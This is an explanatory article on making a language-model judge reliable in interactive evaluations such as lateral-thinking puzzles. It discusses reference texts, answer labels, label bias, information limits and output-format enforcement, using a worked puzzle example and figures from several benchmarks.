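# Keeping a language model judge reliable when it answers the questions of the model being tested

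## What the judge does in an interactive evaluation

Researchers usually compare large language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In most benchmarks, the problem statement contains everything the model needs, but an interactive evaluation withholds some of that information. The model being tested, the *player*, sees an incomplete description and has to question a second party that knows the rest. In the tests discussed here, that second party is another language model, the *judge*. The judge has a text that the player never sees, the *hidden truth*, which may be the full story behind a riddle, a case file or the worked solution to a mathematics problem. The judge must reply under fixed rules, often with a single word. The player has a *turn budget*, a maximum number of questions and submissions, and must give a final answer before the budget runs out.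 Since the player can get the missing information only from the judge, its score depends on the judge's answers as well as its own work.

These tests most often use situation puzzles, also known as lateral thinking puzzles or turtle soup. Each is a short, odd story that players must explain by asking yes-or-no questions of a host who knows the answer. *LatEval* (2023) used a model such as GPT-4 as the host and instructed it to answer only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and to volunteer nothing. *Weak-eval-Strong* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) called the two roles player and judge and built a collection of 975 puzzles.

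### The protocol of Interactive Benchmarks

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules of the game more fully than most papers. Experts from puzzle-solving associations chose 46 puzzles for it. The opening story of each puzzle had to leave the explanation open, so that a player would need to ask questions, and the hidden explanation had to contain enough detail for the judge to answer those questions and assess the final answer.

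A game lasts at most 20 rounds. In each round, the player either asks a yes-or-no question or submits a complete explanation. The judge answers a question with *yes*, *no*, *both* (when parts of the question have different answers) or *irrelevant* (when the question has no bearing on the causes of the story). It marks a submission *correct* or *incorrect*. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player makes a correct submission, which ends the game. After an incorrect submission, the player continues with any remaining rounds.

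Yue and colleagues state the player's task as an optimisation problem, which amounts to this:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \Pr\big(\hat{y}=y^{\star}(x)\big) \text{ while keeping } c(a_1)+c(a_2)+\dots+c(a_T)\le B$$

Here $x$ is a puzzle and $y^{\star}(x)$ is its hidden truth. The player's policy $\pi$ picks each move based on everything the player has seen so far. The move in round $t$ is $a_t$, which uses $c(a_t)$ of the total budget $B$, and there are $T$ rounds. The player's last submission is $\hat{y}$, and $\Pr$ is the probability that it matches the hidden truth, taken over puzzles and any randomness in the play. The player should maximise this probability without exceeding the budget. In the situation puzzles, every move uses 1 unit of the budget and $B$ is 20. The share of the 46 puzzles that a player solves is the estimate of the probability.

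This formula has no symbol for the judge but depends on it in two places. The player's policy acts on a history that includes the judge's answers. The judge also has to decide whether $\hat{y}=y^{\star}(x)$, because two people will word the same explanation differently and a string comparison would miss the match. The definition assumes an "omniscient verifier" in both places, but an actual run uses a language model.

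### Why anyone tests models this way

One reason for using interactive evaluations is that fixed tests are becoming less useful. The announcement of *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark built on text-based video games, described standard knowledge benchmarks as largely saturated and added that success on them does not always carry over to interactive settings. Another reason is that many real tasks start with too little information. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a doctor, who must ask about symptoms before making a diagnosis, and a travel agent, who must ask about the budget. They call this skill active reasoning. A benchmark that supplies all the facts at the start does not test it.

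The situation puzzles do seem to test whether a model can learn by asking questions. Yue and colleagues first had six models explain each story without asking any, and none solved any of the 46 puzzles. With 20 rounds of questions, Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4% (14 puzzles), GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. More rounds helped the better players. Gemini-3-flash solved only 17.4% with five. All six models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so these results are better evidence about the test than about what AI can do.

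Yue and colleagues take the 0% as a sign that shortcuts such as memorised solutions do not work on this set. That seems fair, though zero out of 46 is still compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. The jump from 0% to 30.4% is a little harder to interpret, because the interactive player gets further attempts as well as answers to its questions. In one game that they print in full, the player submits an explanation in round 17 that lacks one detail. The judge rules this "incorrect". After learning from the ruling that something is still missing, the player asks two more questions and submits a corrected explanation in round 20.

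### A running example

In one short puzzle of the 46, Ah Xing has nothing to do and is wandering the streets as a primary school lets out. A rude child knocks him over and taunts him instead of apologising. The puzzle is to explain why this delights Ah Xing.

The child demanded to know which class Ah Xing was in and threatened to fetch a big brother to beat him up. Ah Xing is nearly 30 and was pleased that the child took him for a pupil.

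A player might ask the following five questions. The labels are the ones that the hidden truth supports under the rules above.

| | Question | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did something the child said please Ah Xing? | yes | The taunt is what delighted him. |
| 2 | Did the child misjudge Ah Xing's age? | yes | He is nearly 30 and the child took him for a pupil. |
| 3 | Is Ah Xing a pupil at the school? | no | He is an adult. |
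| 4 | Did the child threaten Ah Xing and see that he was an adult? | both | The threat is real, but the child did not see an adult. |
| 5 | Had it rained that day? | irrelevant | The weather plays no part in the explanation. |

Even here the judge must make an inference. The solution contains no statement that the child "misjudged" anything, so to answer question 2 the judge must combine "nearly 30" with the child's question about his class.

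### Two jobs, and how both differ from grading

The judge in this protocol answers questions during the game and rules on submissions. Ruling on a submission means comparing one finished explanation with another, while answering a question requires the judge to work out what the hidden truth implies about something nobody foresaw when writing the puzzle. A model can be noticeably better at one task than the other. On the hard puzzles in Chen and colleagues' study, Llama3-70B agreed with human judges on about 83% of final rulings but only 71% of answers to questions. WizardLM-2, their preferred judge, showed no such gap. The ruling figures are less precise because they rest on just 156 human judgements across all difficulty levels, against 2,271 for the answers.

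AR-Bench, the benchmark of Zhou, Feng and colleagues, splits the two jobs in its situation puzzles. A Llama model answers the questions, and a formula scores the final explanation by its character overlap with the reference. In *Game of Questions* (Świat, Hein and Cymanowski, 2025), one model does both jobs. It answers 20 questions about a person, animal or object and then checks whether the player has named it. The judge in the webpage task of *Interactive Benchmarks* also does both. It answers yes-or-no questions about a target page for 20 rounds and then scores the player's final page on five dimensions, including layout and text.

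Some interactive evaluations don't need a language model to answer the player. *InteractBench* (2026) uses programming problems in which the player queries a hidden test case and an ordinary program computes each reply. This kind of program, called an *algorithmic oracle*, needs a formal description of the problem. Ah Xing's story has no such description, and a player may ask anything about it in any words, so a language model answers instead.

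A *grader*, by contrast, is a language model that scores or compares finished outputs and answers no questions. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", which Świat and colleagues define as a separate model instance that calculates the metrics. Chen and colleagues contrast their judge with graders of this kind, which typically have to be stronger than the models they assess. They argue that a judge that is given the solution only has to recognise a match, so its strength relative to the player stops mattering once somebody has verified that it can do this. The argument is persuasive for rulings but less so for answers, because a player can always ask something subtler than the questions on which the judge passed its check.

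### What one wrong "no" does

Suppose the player asks question 2, whether the child misjudged Ah Xing's age, and the judge wrongly answers "no".

A careful player now rules out every explanation in which the child gets his age wrong, including the true one. Plenty of others remain. Ah Xing may have hoped to claim compensation for the fall, he may have recognised a lost relative, or he may be a ghost who is glad that somebody can see him. The judge truthfully answers "no" to each of these, using up a round each time. These answers only narrow a list that no longer includes the true explanation.

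The false answer can do more harm by changing how the player interprets later true ones. Suppose the player next asks question 3 and correctly learns that Ah Xing is not a pupil. It infers that he is an adult and, because it was wrongly told that the child did not misjudge his age, that the child saw an adult. It then asks question 4, whether the child threatened him and saw that he was an adult. The judge correctly replies "both", which means that one half of the question is false. The player has already inferred that the second half is true, so it validly concludes that there was no threat and drops the remark that holds the solution.

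*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) gives this a mathematical form. In its model, the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions constrain one another, and an oracle flips each true answer independently with some fixed probability. The loss is the number of wrong entries in the solver's final list of answers, including those the solver inferred without asking. That is also the right thing to count for Ah Xing, because the judge's one mistake left the player with several.

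If a grader misreads a finished explanation, one score is wrong, but the explanation is unchanged and anybody can grade it again. If the judge answers a question wrongly in mid-game, regrading doesn't help, because the player might not have asked any of the later questions otherwise. The only remedy is to play the game again. Wrong rulings on the player's explanation fall between these two cases. A false "correct" ends the game and makes one score wrong, much like a grader's error, while a false "incorrect" lets the game continue and sends the player away from an explanation that was right.

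*What to Ask Next?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in which the judge wrongly answered "no". In the puzzle, the narrator promises to bring rescue to co-workers stranded in the desert, the boss prevents it, and the co-workers die. In round 12 the player asked whether the broken promise had directly caused harm to the benefactor, meaning the co-workers, and the judge answered "no". The player failed, but the judge's error was not the only cause. In round 13 the player went back to asking about a physical object, an idea that earlier answers had already ruled out. Zhou and colleagues believe that flawed judges "systematically" derail players. The mechanism is plausible, but one game in which both the judge and the player made mistakes does not show how often it happens.

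### Accuracy, consistency and neutrality

A judge can fail on accuracy, consistency or neutrality. *Accuracy* is the share of its answers that are correct under the stated rules. *Consistency* means that it gives compatible answers to repeated, reworded, negated or logically linked questions. *Neutrality* means that it reveals only what the rules allow in reply to the question asked, and treats all players alike.

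Accurate answers are sure to be consistent only when the rules allow a single correct answer to each question. For example, a player might ask whether Ah Xing had met the child before, a detail the solution doesn't include. "No" is defensible because the child plainly treats him as a stranger, and "irrelevant" is defensible because the answer doesn't affect the solution. If the judge answers "no" in round 4 and "irrelevant" to a rewording in round 9, neither answer is a clear error, but the player is left unsure why the answer changed.

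A judge that is consistently wrong is harder to catch than one that makes random slips. It might misread the solution and assume throughout that the child saw an adult. It would then answer "no" to question 2, "no" when the player asks whether the child took him for a pupil, and "yes" when the player asks whether the child knew he was grown up. These answers are consistent with each other, so repeating a question would not reveal the mistake, as it might with a random slip.

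A judge needs to be more than neutral. One that answered "yes" or "no" at random would leak nothing and favour no model, but it would be useless.

Some existing judges are accurate but not neutral. The judge that Zhou, Wu and colleagues built must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and its prompt forbids hints. A second prompt then checks whether the question touches on a list of key clues, and if so the system attaches a "Key Clue" marker to the answer. To question 2 about Ah Xing, such a judge would reply "yes" and, in effect, tell the player to stop looking elsewhere. The marker is an open part of their design, so it breaks no rule there, but under a plain yes-or-no rule it would be a *leak*, meaning information beyond the permitted answer. The leak would apparently be large, since removing the marker lowered the overall score of a player based on DeepSeek-R1 from 57.14 to 46.73. They ran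 each puzzle only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a similar effect with oracles that choose among permissible replies. A cooperative oracle, which picks the truthful value that most reduces the player's uncertainty, made the evaluations strictly easier.

An evaluation can treat players unequally even if the judge leaks nothing. In the main experiments of Zhou, Wu and colleagues, each model played against a judge running on the same model, so Llama3-8B, the weakest of the six, got answers to its questions from Llama3-8B, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yue and colleagues avoided this by giving all six of their players the same judge, Grok-4.1-fast, although it was also one of the six.

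## Preparing the hidden truth and the rules for answering

A judge has to improvise when a player asks about a fact that the hidden truth doesn't contain, such as whether Ah Xing lives alone, and it may answer differently if the player rewords the question. The judge's reliability therefore depends partly on what somebody writes before the first game: a reference text that settles the questions players are likely to ask, and rules for the questions it leaves open.

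### How much the reference should settle

Yue and colleagues filtered a larger pool of situation puzzles down to the 46 they used. Their "Ambiguity Resolution" filter kept a puzzle only if its hidden explanation had enough detail to account for the opening story. They also standardised the length of the stories and how each one refers to its characters and objects.

Experts can check fairly easily whether an explanation accounts for a story, but checking whether it will settle the players' questions is much harder because the players haven't asked any yet. In the game that Yue and colleagues print in full, for example, the narrator has always shared a bed with two older brothers, loses one to illness and then kills the other. The hidden explanation is that the brothers slept on either side of the narrator, who couldn't get used to the empty side and thought of cutting the surviving brother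 in half to fill both.

That explanation accounts for the whole story, but it doesn't settle whether the eldest brother had started rolling over onto the narrator in his sleep. When the player asked this in round 2, the judge answered "no". In round 18, the player asked whether the narrator wanted the body as "a physical barrier or weight", and the judge answered "yes", although the explanation mentions neither. Both answers steer the player well enough, but they are the judge's own additions to the story, and a different judge could reasonably make different ones.

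Short references leave more room for this. The reference answers in Chen and colleagues' collection average about 46 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. In one puzzle, a driver without headlights avoids a black cat under a broken streetlamp, and the entire reference is that it was daylight. A judge can infer from this that the road was not dark, but cannot tell whether the driver was speeding.

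Adding detail can also lead the judge to reject a submission that leaves some of it out. In another of their puzzles, a hunter fires his gun, realises his mistake seconds later and is dead within minutes. According to the reference, he was in snow-capped mountains, the shot set off an avalanche that covered him, and he "died of strangulation". In a sample game, the player submitted the avalanche explanation in round 7, and the judge rejected it for lacking the specific cause of death. The player needed three more questions and a second submission to supply it. An author who adds facts to help the judge answer questions should therefore mark which of them a final submission must contain.

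The author can find the gaps by having a few people or models play the puzzle and collecting the questions on which two readers of the reference disagree. The author can then add a line to the reference to settle each one. For Ah Xing, adding "he is not a pupil at any school" and "he has never met the child before" would remove two sources of trouble.

### References that are wrong

The author of a story decides what happened in it, so the reference for a situation puzzle is usually true by definition, but it can still contain the wrong word. The reference for the hunter puzzle says he was strangled, although nobody strangled him and he presumably suffocated under the snow. When the player asked about a lack of oxygen, the judge sensibly disregarded the wrong word and answered "yes", but a more literal judge might have answered "no".

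In mathematics and science, the reference can be false. A judge working from a faulty solution may answer "no" when the player proposes a correct intermediate step, which does the same harm as any other wrong "no". When a strong player keeps returning to an answer the judge rejects, somebody should recheck the reference.

Another option is to check against an outside source, where one exists. For its medical tasks, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* took 59 diagnostic procedures from textbooks and guidelines. Its authors proofread each one by hand against the source, making sure every branch led to a single outcome, and a clinical expert reviewed ten samples.

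### The answering rules of TurtleSoup-Bench

No reference settles every question, so the judge also needs rules. The fullest published set of rules comes with TurtleSoup-Bench (2025), the puzzle collection that Zhou, Wu and colleagues built for *What to Ask Next?*. It contains 400 puzzles, each in Chinese and English. Of these, 300 came from online puzzle communities, and five experienced designers wrote the other 100, spending 40 to 60 minutes on each. The hidden explanations average about 143 tokens, roughly three times the length of those in Chen and colleagues' collection, though the comparison is loose because the languages differ. A player may ask up to 30 questions.

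The judge sees the opening story, the full explanation and the player's question, which the prompt treats as a guess to be checked. Its rules are as follows:

- **Yes:** The texts state the guess, or it follows from them by "direct and necessary logical inference".
- **No:** The guess contradicts the texts, or the same kind of inference shows it to be false.
- **Unknown:** The texts don't mention the guess and no such inference settles it, or settling it would take outside common sense or assumptions.
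- **Sources:** The judge must never use outside knowledge.
- **Form:** The judge replies with the one word and gives no explanation, reasoning or hint.

If $T$ stands for everything in the two texts, $q$ for the guess and $\models$ for "necessarily implies", the first three rules amount to this:

$$\text{answer}(q)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } T\models q\\ \text{no} & \text{if } T\models \text{not } q\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

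The "yes" rule works well on the running example. It covers question 1, about the remark that pleased Ah Xing, and the short inference needed to answer question 2, about whether the child misjudged his age.

The "no" rule works badly for question 3, whether Ah Xing is a pupil at the school. Any reader would answer "no", but under the rule the judge must strictly answer "unknown", because the texts never rule it out. Getting from "nearly 30" to "not in primary school" requires knowing how schools work. His delight at looking like a student also suggests that he isn't one, but that inference requires knowing how people behave. Most models would probably ignore the rule here and answer "no", which is the better answer, but the prompt then gives no guidance on how much common sense the judge may use for the next question.

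This rule may explain one of the errors that Zhou and colleagues attribute to a judge. In the puzzle, a grandmother promises the narrator all her property but leaves the narrator nothing in her will. The real inheritance is a rare stamp on the envelope, a gift that only the narrator, a stamp enthusiast, would understand. The player asked whether the grandmother had intended the narrator to discover the gift unaided, and the judge answered "unknown". Zhou and colleagues say the model failed to grasp her intentions. She very likely did intend it, but their prompt allows only necessary inferences and warns against "subjective speculation", so a judge that followed the prompt closely could give the same answer.

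The judge's use of common sense needs limits because it can lead to wrong answers. In one of the collection's supernatural puzzles, a programmer walking home every evening sees a terrified child beside a slide. The slide is a time machine, and the child is the programmer himself. A judge relying on common sense would wrongly deny that he was in two places at once. A workable compromise is to let the judge assume what any adult would take for granted about the world, unless the text contradicts it, but no particular facts about the characters. Under this rule, Ah Xing is not a pupil, and whether he lives alone remains unknown.

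The "unknown" rule fits question 5, about the rain, which neither text mentions. But in the main text of their paper, Zhou and colleagues define the label to also cover facts that have no bearing on the mystery. Suppose a player asks whether Ah Xing was out walking. The prompt requires "yes" because the opening story states that he was, while the definition in the main text points to "unknown". A builder has to pick one definition and use it everywhere, including in the player's instructions.

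The rules also don't tell the judge what to do when the opening story and the explanation conflict. In another TurtleSoup-Bench puzzle, a man comes home to find "a woman" with a handgun threatening to kill him. The explanation reveals that this person is a male actor in disguise, trying to prove his skill to a critic. If the player asks whether the person with the gun is a woman, the opening story supports "yes" and the explanation supports "no". Opening stories in this genre are often deliberately misleading, so the prompt should state that the full explanation takes priority.

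The ban on explanations keeps the judge from revealing that Ah Xing is an adult when the player only asked whether he is a pupil. But the same sentence also bans reasoning, so a model that doesn't reason internally before it replies, such as Llama3-8B, has to settle the question in a single word. A builder can avoid this by letting the judge write out its reasoning and removing that reasoning before the player sees the reply.

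### Two questions at once

The TurtleSoup-Bench prompt has no rule for questions with several parts. Question 4 asks whether the child threatened Ah Xing and saw that he was an adult. Only the first part is true, so logically the judge should answer "no", but then the player doesn't learn that the threat was real.

The older guidelines of Chen and colleagues, which also permit subtle hints after a wrong submission, require the judge to answer only the first of several questions. This rule is easy to apply when a player writes two separate questions. But if the judge treated each half of question 4 as a question, it would answer "yes" because of the threat. The player would probably conclude that the child had seen an adult, which is false and leads away from the solution.

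The player could guard against this if it knew the rule, but Chen and colleagues don't mention it in their instructions for players, which promise a truthful answer to any yes-or-no question. In the hunter game, the player asked whether falling rocks or debris had killed him "or was the cause of death something else" connected with the avalanche. The judge answered "no". That would be the wrong answer to the question as a whole, because the cause was something else. The player correctly guessed that the judge was answering only the first half. A builder who adopts the rule should put it in both the judge's and the player's prompts.

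### What Interactive Benchmarks publishes

The paper by Yue and colleagues defines the four labels but doesn't include the judge's prompt, though its appendix reproduces the prompts for poker and a trust game. The overview page of their public code repository, InteractiveBench, lists a folder for the situation puzzles but doesn't give the judge's prompt or any principle of consistency or neutrality. Anyone who wants the exact wording has to look in the code.

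According to the paper, restricting the judge to a few labels prevents "trivial information leakage". Yue and colleagues also ran player and judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation from a model's output, to make results easier to reproduce. Neither measure helps the judge decide how to answer a question the reference doesn't cover, so the paper leaves unclear whether the "no" about the brother rolling over followed a rule or was the model's own choice. Printing the judge's prompt beside the scores would clear this up with almost no effort.

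### When a program can answer instead

If fixed rules determine every answer, an algorithmic oracle can replace the language model. *InteractBench* uses one for programming problems. MT-InfoSeek, the set of 9,006 tasks in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), uses them for logic, arithmetic and gene regulation, which supply 7,006 of the tasks. Each problem has the form

$$P=\langle \mathcal{X},\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C},\mathcal{A},Y\rangle$$

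Here $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of variables, $\mathcal{D}$ gives the values each may take, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of constraints that link them. The player already knows the values in $\mathcal{A}$ and has to work out the target $Y$.

The paper illustrates this with an animal-guessing game. Suppose the player knows only that the hidden animal can swim, and the candidates are a penguin and a dolphin. Both fit, so the problem is *underspecified*, meaning the constraints and the known values allow more than one answer. The player asks for the variable `has_feathers`. The program looks up its value for the hidden animal and returns "true", which rules out the dolphin and leaves the penguin. Asking again would return the same value.

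With a shark and a turtle as further candidates, the player may need more questions. Ordinary zoology gives these values:

| | has_gills | lays_eggs | has_feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | true | either | false |
| Dolphin | false | false | false |
| Penguin | false | true | true |
| Turtle | false | true | false |

The player needs all three traits to be sure of identifying any of the four animals, because any two traits can leave a pair of animals looking alike. The paper calls this number $k$, the size of the smallest set of variables whose values always determine the target. A particular animal may take fewer questions. For example, gills alone identify the shark. Feathers alone identify the penguin, and only the turtle takes all three questions, though the paper mistakenly says the penguin does. A program checking the definition against the table would have caught this mistake,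 which is a good reason to write references in this form.

The table also has a gap for whether sharks lay eggs, because some do and others bear live young. A language model would have to improvise an answer, but the program follows a fixed policy. In the main experiments on these tasks, it returns whichever permitted value leaves the most candidates. If the hidden animal is a shark, it returns "true", which leaves the shark, penguin and turtle, because "false" would leave only the shark and dolphin. Under another policy, the program may reply "not sure".

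Gene regulation works the same way with less familiar variables. Each gene is active or inactive, and rules from published models determine how the genes switch one another on and off. In one small network, an inactive input signal allows one stable state. An active signal allows two, which differ only in whether miR-200 is active, so a player who has to name the full state needs to ask only about miR-200. The program's answers always follow from the rules, but a wrong rule would still produce wrong answers.

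In these tasks, the player can't ask its own questions and must pick a variable from a list. This does little harm in a logic problem, but it would ruin Ah Xing's puzzle. The list would have to include something like "the age the child takes him for", and a player that reads this has nearly solved the puzzle. MT-InfoSeek adds decoys to some of its lists, but they would help only a little here, because a player with 20 rounds can work through much of a list. A program is the better choice when the author can list the possible questions without giving away the answer.

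MT-InfoSeek goes back to language models for free-form questions. In its version of Twenty Questions, a model answers whatever the player asks about the hidden target. In its medical tasks, the player still asks in its own words, but the language model only matches the question to an item on a diagnostic pathway, and the reply comes from the value on file for that item. The model can still pick the wrong item, as the paper's audit of its judges confirmed, but it has much less opportunity to invent a finding. This method works better for a case file than for a story because a case file is already a list of findings.

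## Choosing the permitted answers and enforcing the format

A judge can interpret a question correctly and still mislead the player when none of its permitted answers fits. For example, a judge limited to "yes" and "no" has to guess when a player asks whether Ah Xing lives alone. The builder therefore has to choose answers that fit the questions players ask and make sure the judge uses only those.

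### Labels for awkward questions

Versions of Twenty Questions often allow only "yes" and "no" as answers. The judge's prompt in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) allows those two words for questions about the hidden thing, reserves "Correct" for a right guess, and has no rule for unclear questions. In the city-guessing game of *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026), the judge may also ask for clarification or, if neither "yes" nor "no" will do, provide "minimal helpful information". This avoids some forced answers, but the reply is then free text and the judge decides how much help is minimal.

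Other benchmarks add one or two labels for questions that don't fit "yes" or "no", but they differ on which questions those are. TurtleSoup-Bench adds "unknown", while *LatEval* and Chen and colleagues add "irrelevant". The Twenty Questions tasks in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* add "pass" for ambiguous questions, and *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses "maybe" similarly. Yue and colleagues add two labels, "both" and "irrelevant", and *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also adds two, "partially" and "unknown".

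The table shows how five of these sets handle four questions about Ah Xing. The first question has two parts, only one of which is true. The second has a false presupposition, because Ah Xing is not a pupil and has no teacher. The third can't be answered from the texts, and the fourth asks about something true but unimportant. Where a cell has more than one answer, the published definitions leave the choice to the judge.

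| Label set | Did the child threaten him and see that he was an adult? | Did his teacher see him fall? | Does he live alone? | Was he out walking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | no | no | a guess | yes |
| yes, no, unknown | no | no | unknown | yes or unknown |
| yes, no, irrelevant | no | no or irrelevant | irrelevant | yes or irrelevant |
| yes, no, both, irrelevant | both | no, both or irrelevant | irrelevant | yes or irrelevant |
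| yes, no, pass | no or pass | no or pass | pass | yes |

On the two-part question, the player can learn that something in it was true only from the answer "both", and it still needs another round to find out which part. Yue and colleagues also define "both" to cover underspecified questions with mixed truth values, so a player who receives it can't be sure whether its question had two parts or was just vague.

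None of the sets deals properly with the question about the teacher. "No" is literally correct, since no teacher saw him fall, but it doesn't correct a player that has assumed Ah Xing is a pupil. The webpage task of Yue and colleagues can have the same problem because every question takes the form "Compared with the target, should I ...?" In one printed game, the player asked whether to change the page's background from light gray to white, and the judge answered "no". That is right if the target is gray, and also if the player's page is already white. The second reading is more likely because the opening description mentions a white background, but "no" doesn't show which reading is correct. A builder could add a label such as "false premise", which would tell the player more than "no" does, but only about the question the player asked.

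A judge that can only answer yes or no must use its own knowledge when the reference lacks a fact. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) compared such a judge, which worked from a list of an object's properties, with human labels on 300 questions. Its errors clustered in size comparisons, such as whether the object was larger than a shoebox, which the list didn't answer directly. "Irrelevant" is an adequate answer to whether Ah Xing lives alone, but "unknown" is much better for a missing fact that would matter if it were true, such as whether he had met the child before.

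"Irrelevant" causes a different problem when the fact asked about is true. If the judge used by Yue and colleagues applied the label strictly, every "yes" would also tell the player that the fact matters, which is a small hint. Their printed game about the brothers suggests that the judge was not so strict. When the player asked whether the bed was a physical piece of furniture, the judge answered "yes". That answer rules out a metaphor, but another judge could reasonably have called the question irrelevant.

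The simplest remedy is for the judge to put truth before relevance, answering "yes" or "no" whenever the reference settles the question and using the other labels only when it doesn't. The labels "yes", "no", "both", "unknown" and "false premise" would then cover all four questions in the table. But each extra label also creates new borderline cases, and the puzzle benchmark TurtleBench instead merged two of its labels.

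### How much one answer can tell the player

A reply from a set of $m$ labels can divide the remaining explanations into at most $m$ groups, so $n$ replies can distinguish at most $m^n$ explanations. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities:

$$\text{information from } n \text{ replies} \le n\log_2 m$$

| Labels | Bits per reply | Bits in 20 replies | Explanations that 20 replies can distinguish |
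|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 3 | 1.58 | 31.7 | about 3.5 billion |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

In the situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues, a player that first submits in round 20 has had only 19 answers, worth at most 38 bits, which is slightly less than the figure in the last row.

Players reach these limits only if every label is equally likely each time. If the player expects label $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average information in a truthful reply is at most

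$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the player expects "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time:

$$H=-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.7\log_2 0.7\approx 0.52+0.36=0.88\text{ bits}$$

The printed webpage game has this split, with six "yes" answers in 20. At that rate, 20 answers carry at most 17.6 bits of information. The player mostly proposed specific additions, such as a "Back to Top" button, and specific guesses are usually wrong.

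Rare labels add less information than the table suggests. If 30% of replies are "yes", 60% are "no", and "both" and "irrelevant" are 5% each, a reply carries about 1.4 bits on average, compared with a maximum of 2 for four labels. Because the extra capacity goes largely unused, the better reason to include "both" is that it avoids misleading the player.

Restricting the judge to fixed labels also limits how much it can leak. With four labels, a reply can leak at most two bits, however badly the judge chooses, while a judge that may add a sentence could leak much more.

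### Labels that models over-use

Some models favour one label regardless of the question. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, gave five models logic problems in which a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine from the premises. "Unknown" was correct for half of them. A model that answered "unknown" every time would therefore have scored 50%, close to what the models achieved with full definitions of the labels:

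| Model | Correct on true or false items | Correct on unknown items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.5% | 76.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 27.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 85.8% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.1% | 52.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 66.6% | 51.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score but rarely recognised when the premises settled a conclusion. GPT-4o, by contrast, often gave a definite answer where none was justified. Ling and colleagues report that the models also used the label "true" too often.

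Small changes to the prompt changed these preferences a lot. After Ling and colleagues added worked examples, GPT-3.5-turbo got 99.4% of the true or false items right and 0.6% of the unknown ones. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, at 50%, although its behaviour had almost reversed. When the prompt suggested a particular label as the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got every unknown item right and every other item wrong. Listing the label names without their definitions lowered overall accuracy in all of the five models except Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

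The models are old, and the logic problems are harder than most questions about Ah Xing, so these figures don't show how biased a current judge would be. They are still a good reason to define every label in the prompt and choose examples carefully. A prompt whose three examples all end in "no" may well bias the judge toward answering "no".

Too many "unknown" answers waste the player's rounds and can make it abandon a correct idea. Too many "yes" answers are probably worse, because the player builds on them. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 60 of 200 questions and "no" for the other 140. A judge gets all 60 right but also answers "yes" to 15% of the others (21 questions). Its accuracy is 89.5%, but 21 of its 81 "yes" answers are wrong, about one in four.

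Raw error counts can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In *AMA-Bench*, a test of AI agents' memory, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared a grader based on Qwen3-32B with human labels on 300 answers. The grader rejected 15 of the 205 correct answers and accepted 7 of the 95 wrong ones, an error rate of about 7% in both groups. The counts alone may suggest a bias towards "no" because the sample had more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

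### Making the judge keep to the labels

The easiest method is to instruct the judge to reply with one permitted word. A capable model will usually do so, but a single reply such as "Yes, though he is older than he looks" can give away a puzzle. A program should therefore check each reply before it reaches the player.

*AgentBench* (2023) used this arrangement in its lateral thinking puzzles, where the program extracted "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" from GPT-3.5-turbo's replies. However, a program that searches for the letters "no" will find them in "I don't know". It is safer to accept a reply only if it consists of exactly one label, and otherwise to ask the judge again.

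The builder also has to decide what happens if the second reply fails. In the poker task of Yue and colleagues, a model that produces an invalid move gets one retry and then folds automatically. A judge has no equivalent of folding. If the program substitutes "irrelevant", it gives the player an unchecked claim about the story. Stopping the game and recording the failure is better, even though someone then has to replay it.

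A schema describes the required structure in a form that software can check. A judge's schema might require an object in JSON (a standard text format for structured data) with one field, whose value must be one of the labels. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* requires more elaborate output. For every question and every candidate answer to the game, its judge returns probabilities for "yes", "no" and "maybe" that sum to 1, plus a field marking whether the question names that candidate exactly.

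Putting a schema in the prompt doesn't guarantee valid output. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six models whose weights anyone can download for answers in JSON and three other formats, and 55.7% of the outputs were valid. With constrained decoding, a method that blocks invalid text while the model is writing, the share rose to 92.2%. An ordinary judge only has to write a single word, which is much easier to get right than a LaTeX document, so it should do better than 55.7% even without constrained decoding.

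### One decoding step with numbers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which for a single step is:

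$$P_C(s)=\begin{cases}P(s)/Z & \text{if token } s \text{ is permitted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the model's original probability for token $s$, and $Z$ is the total probability of all the permitted tokens.

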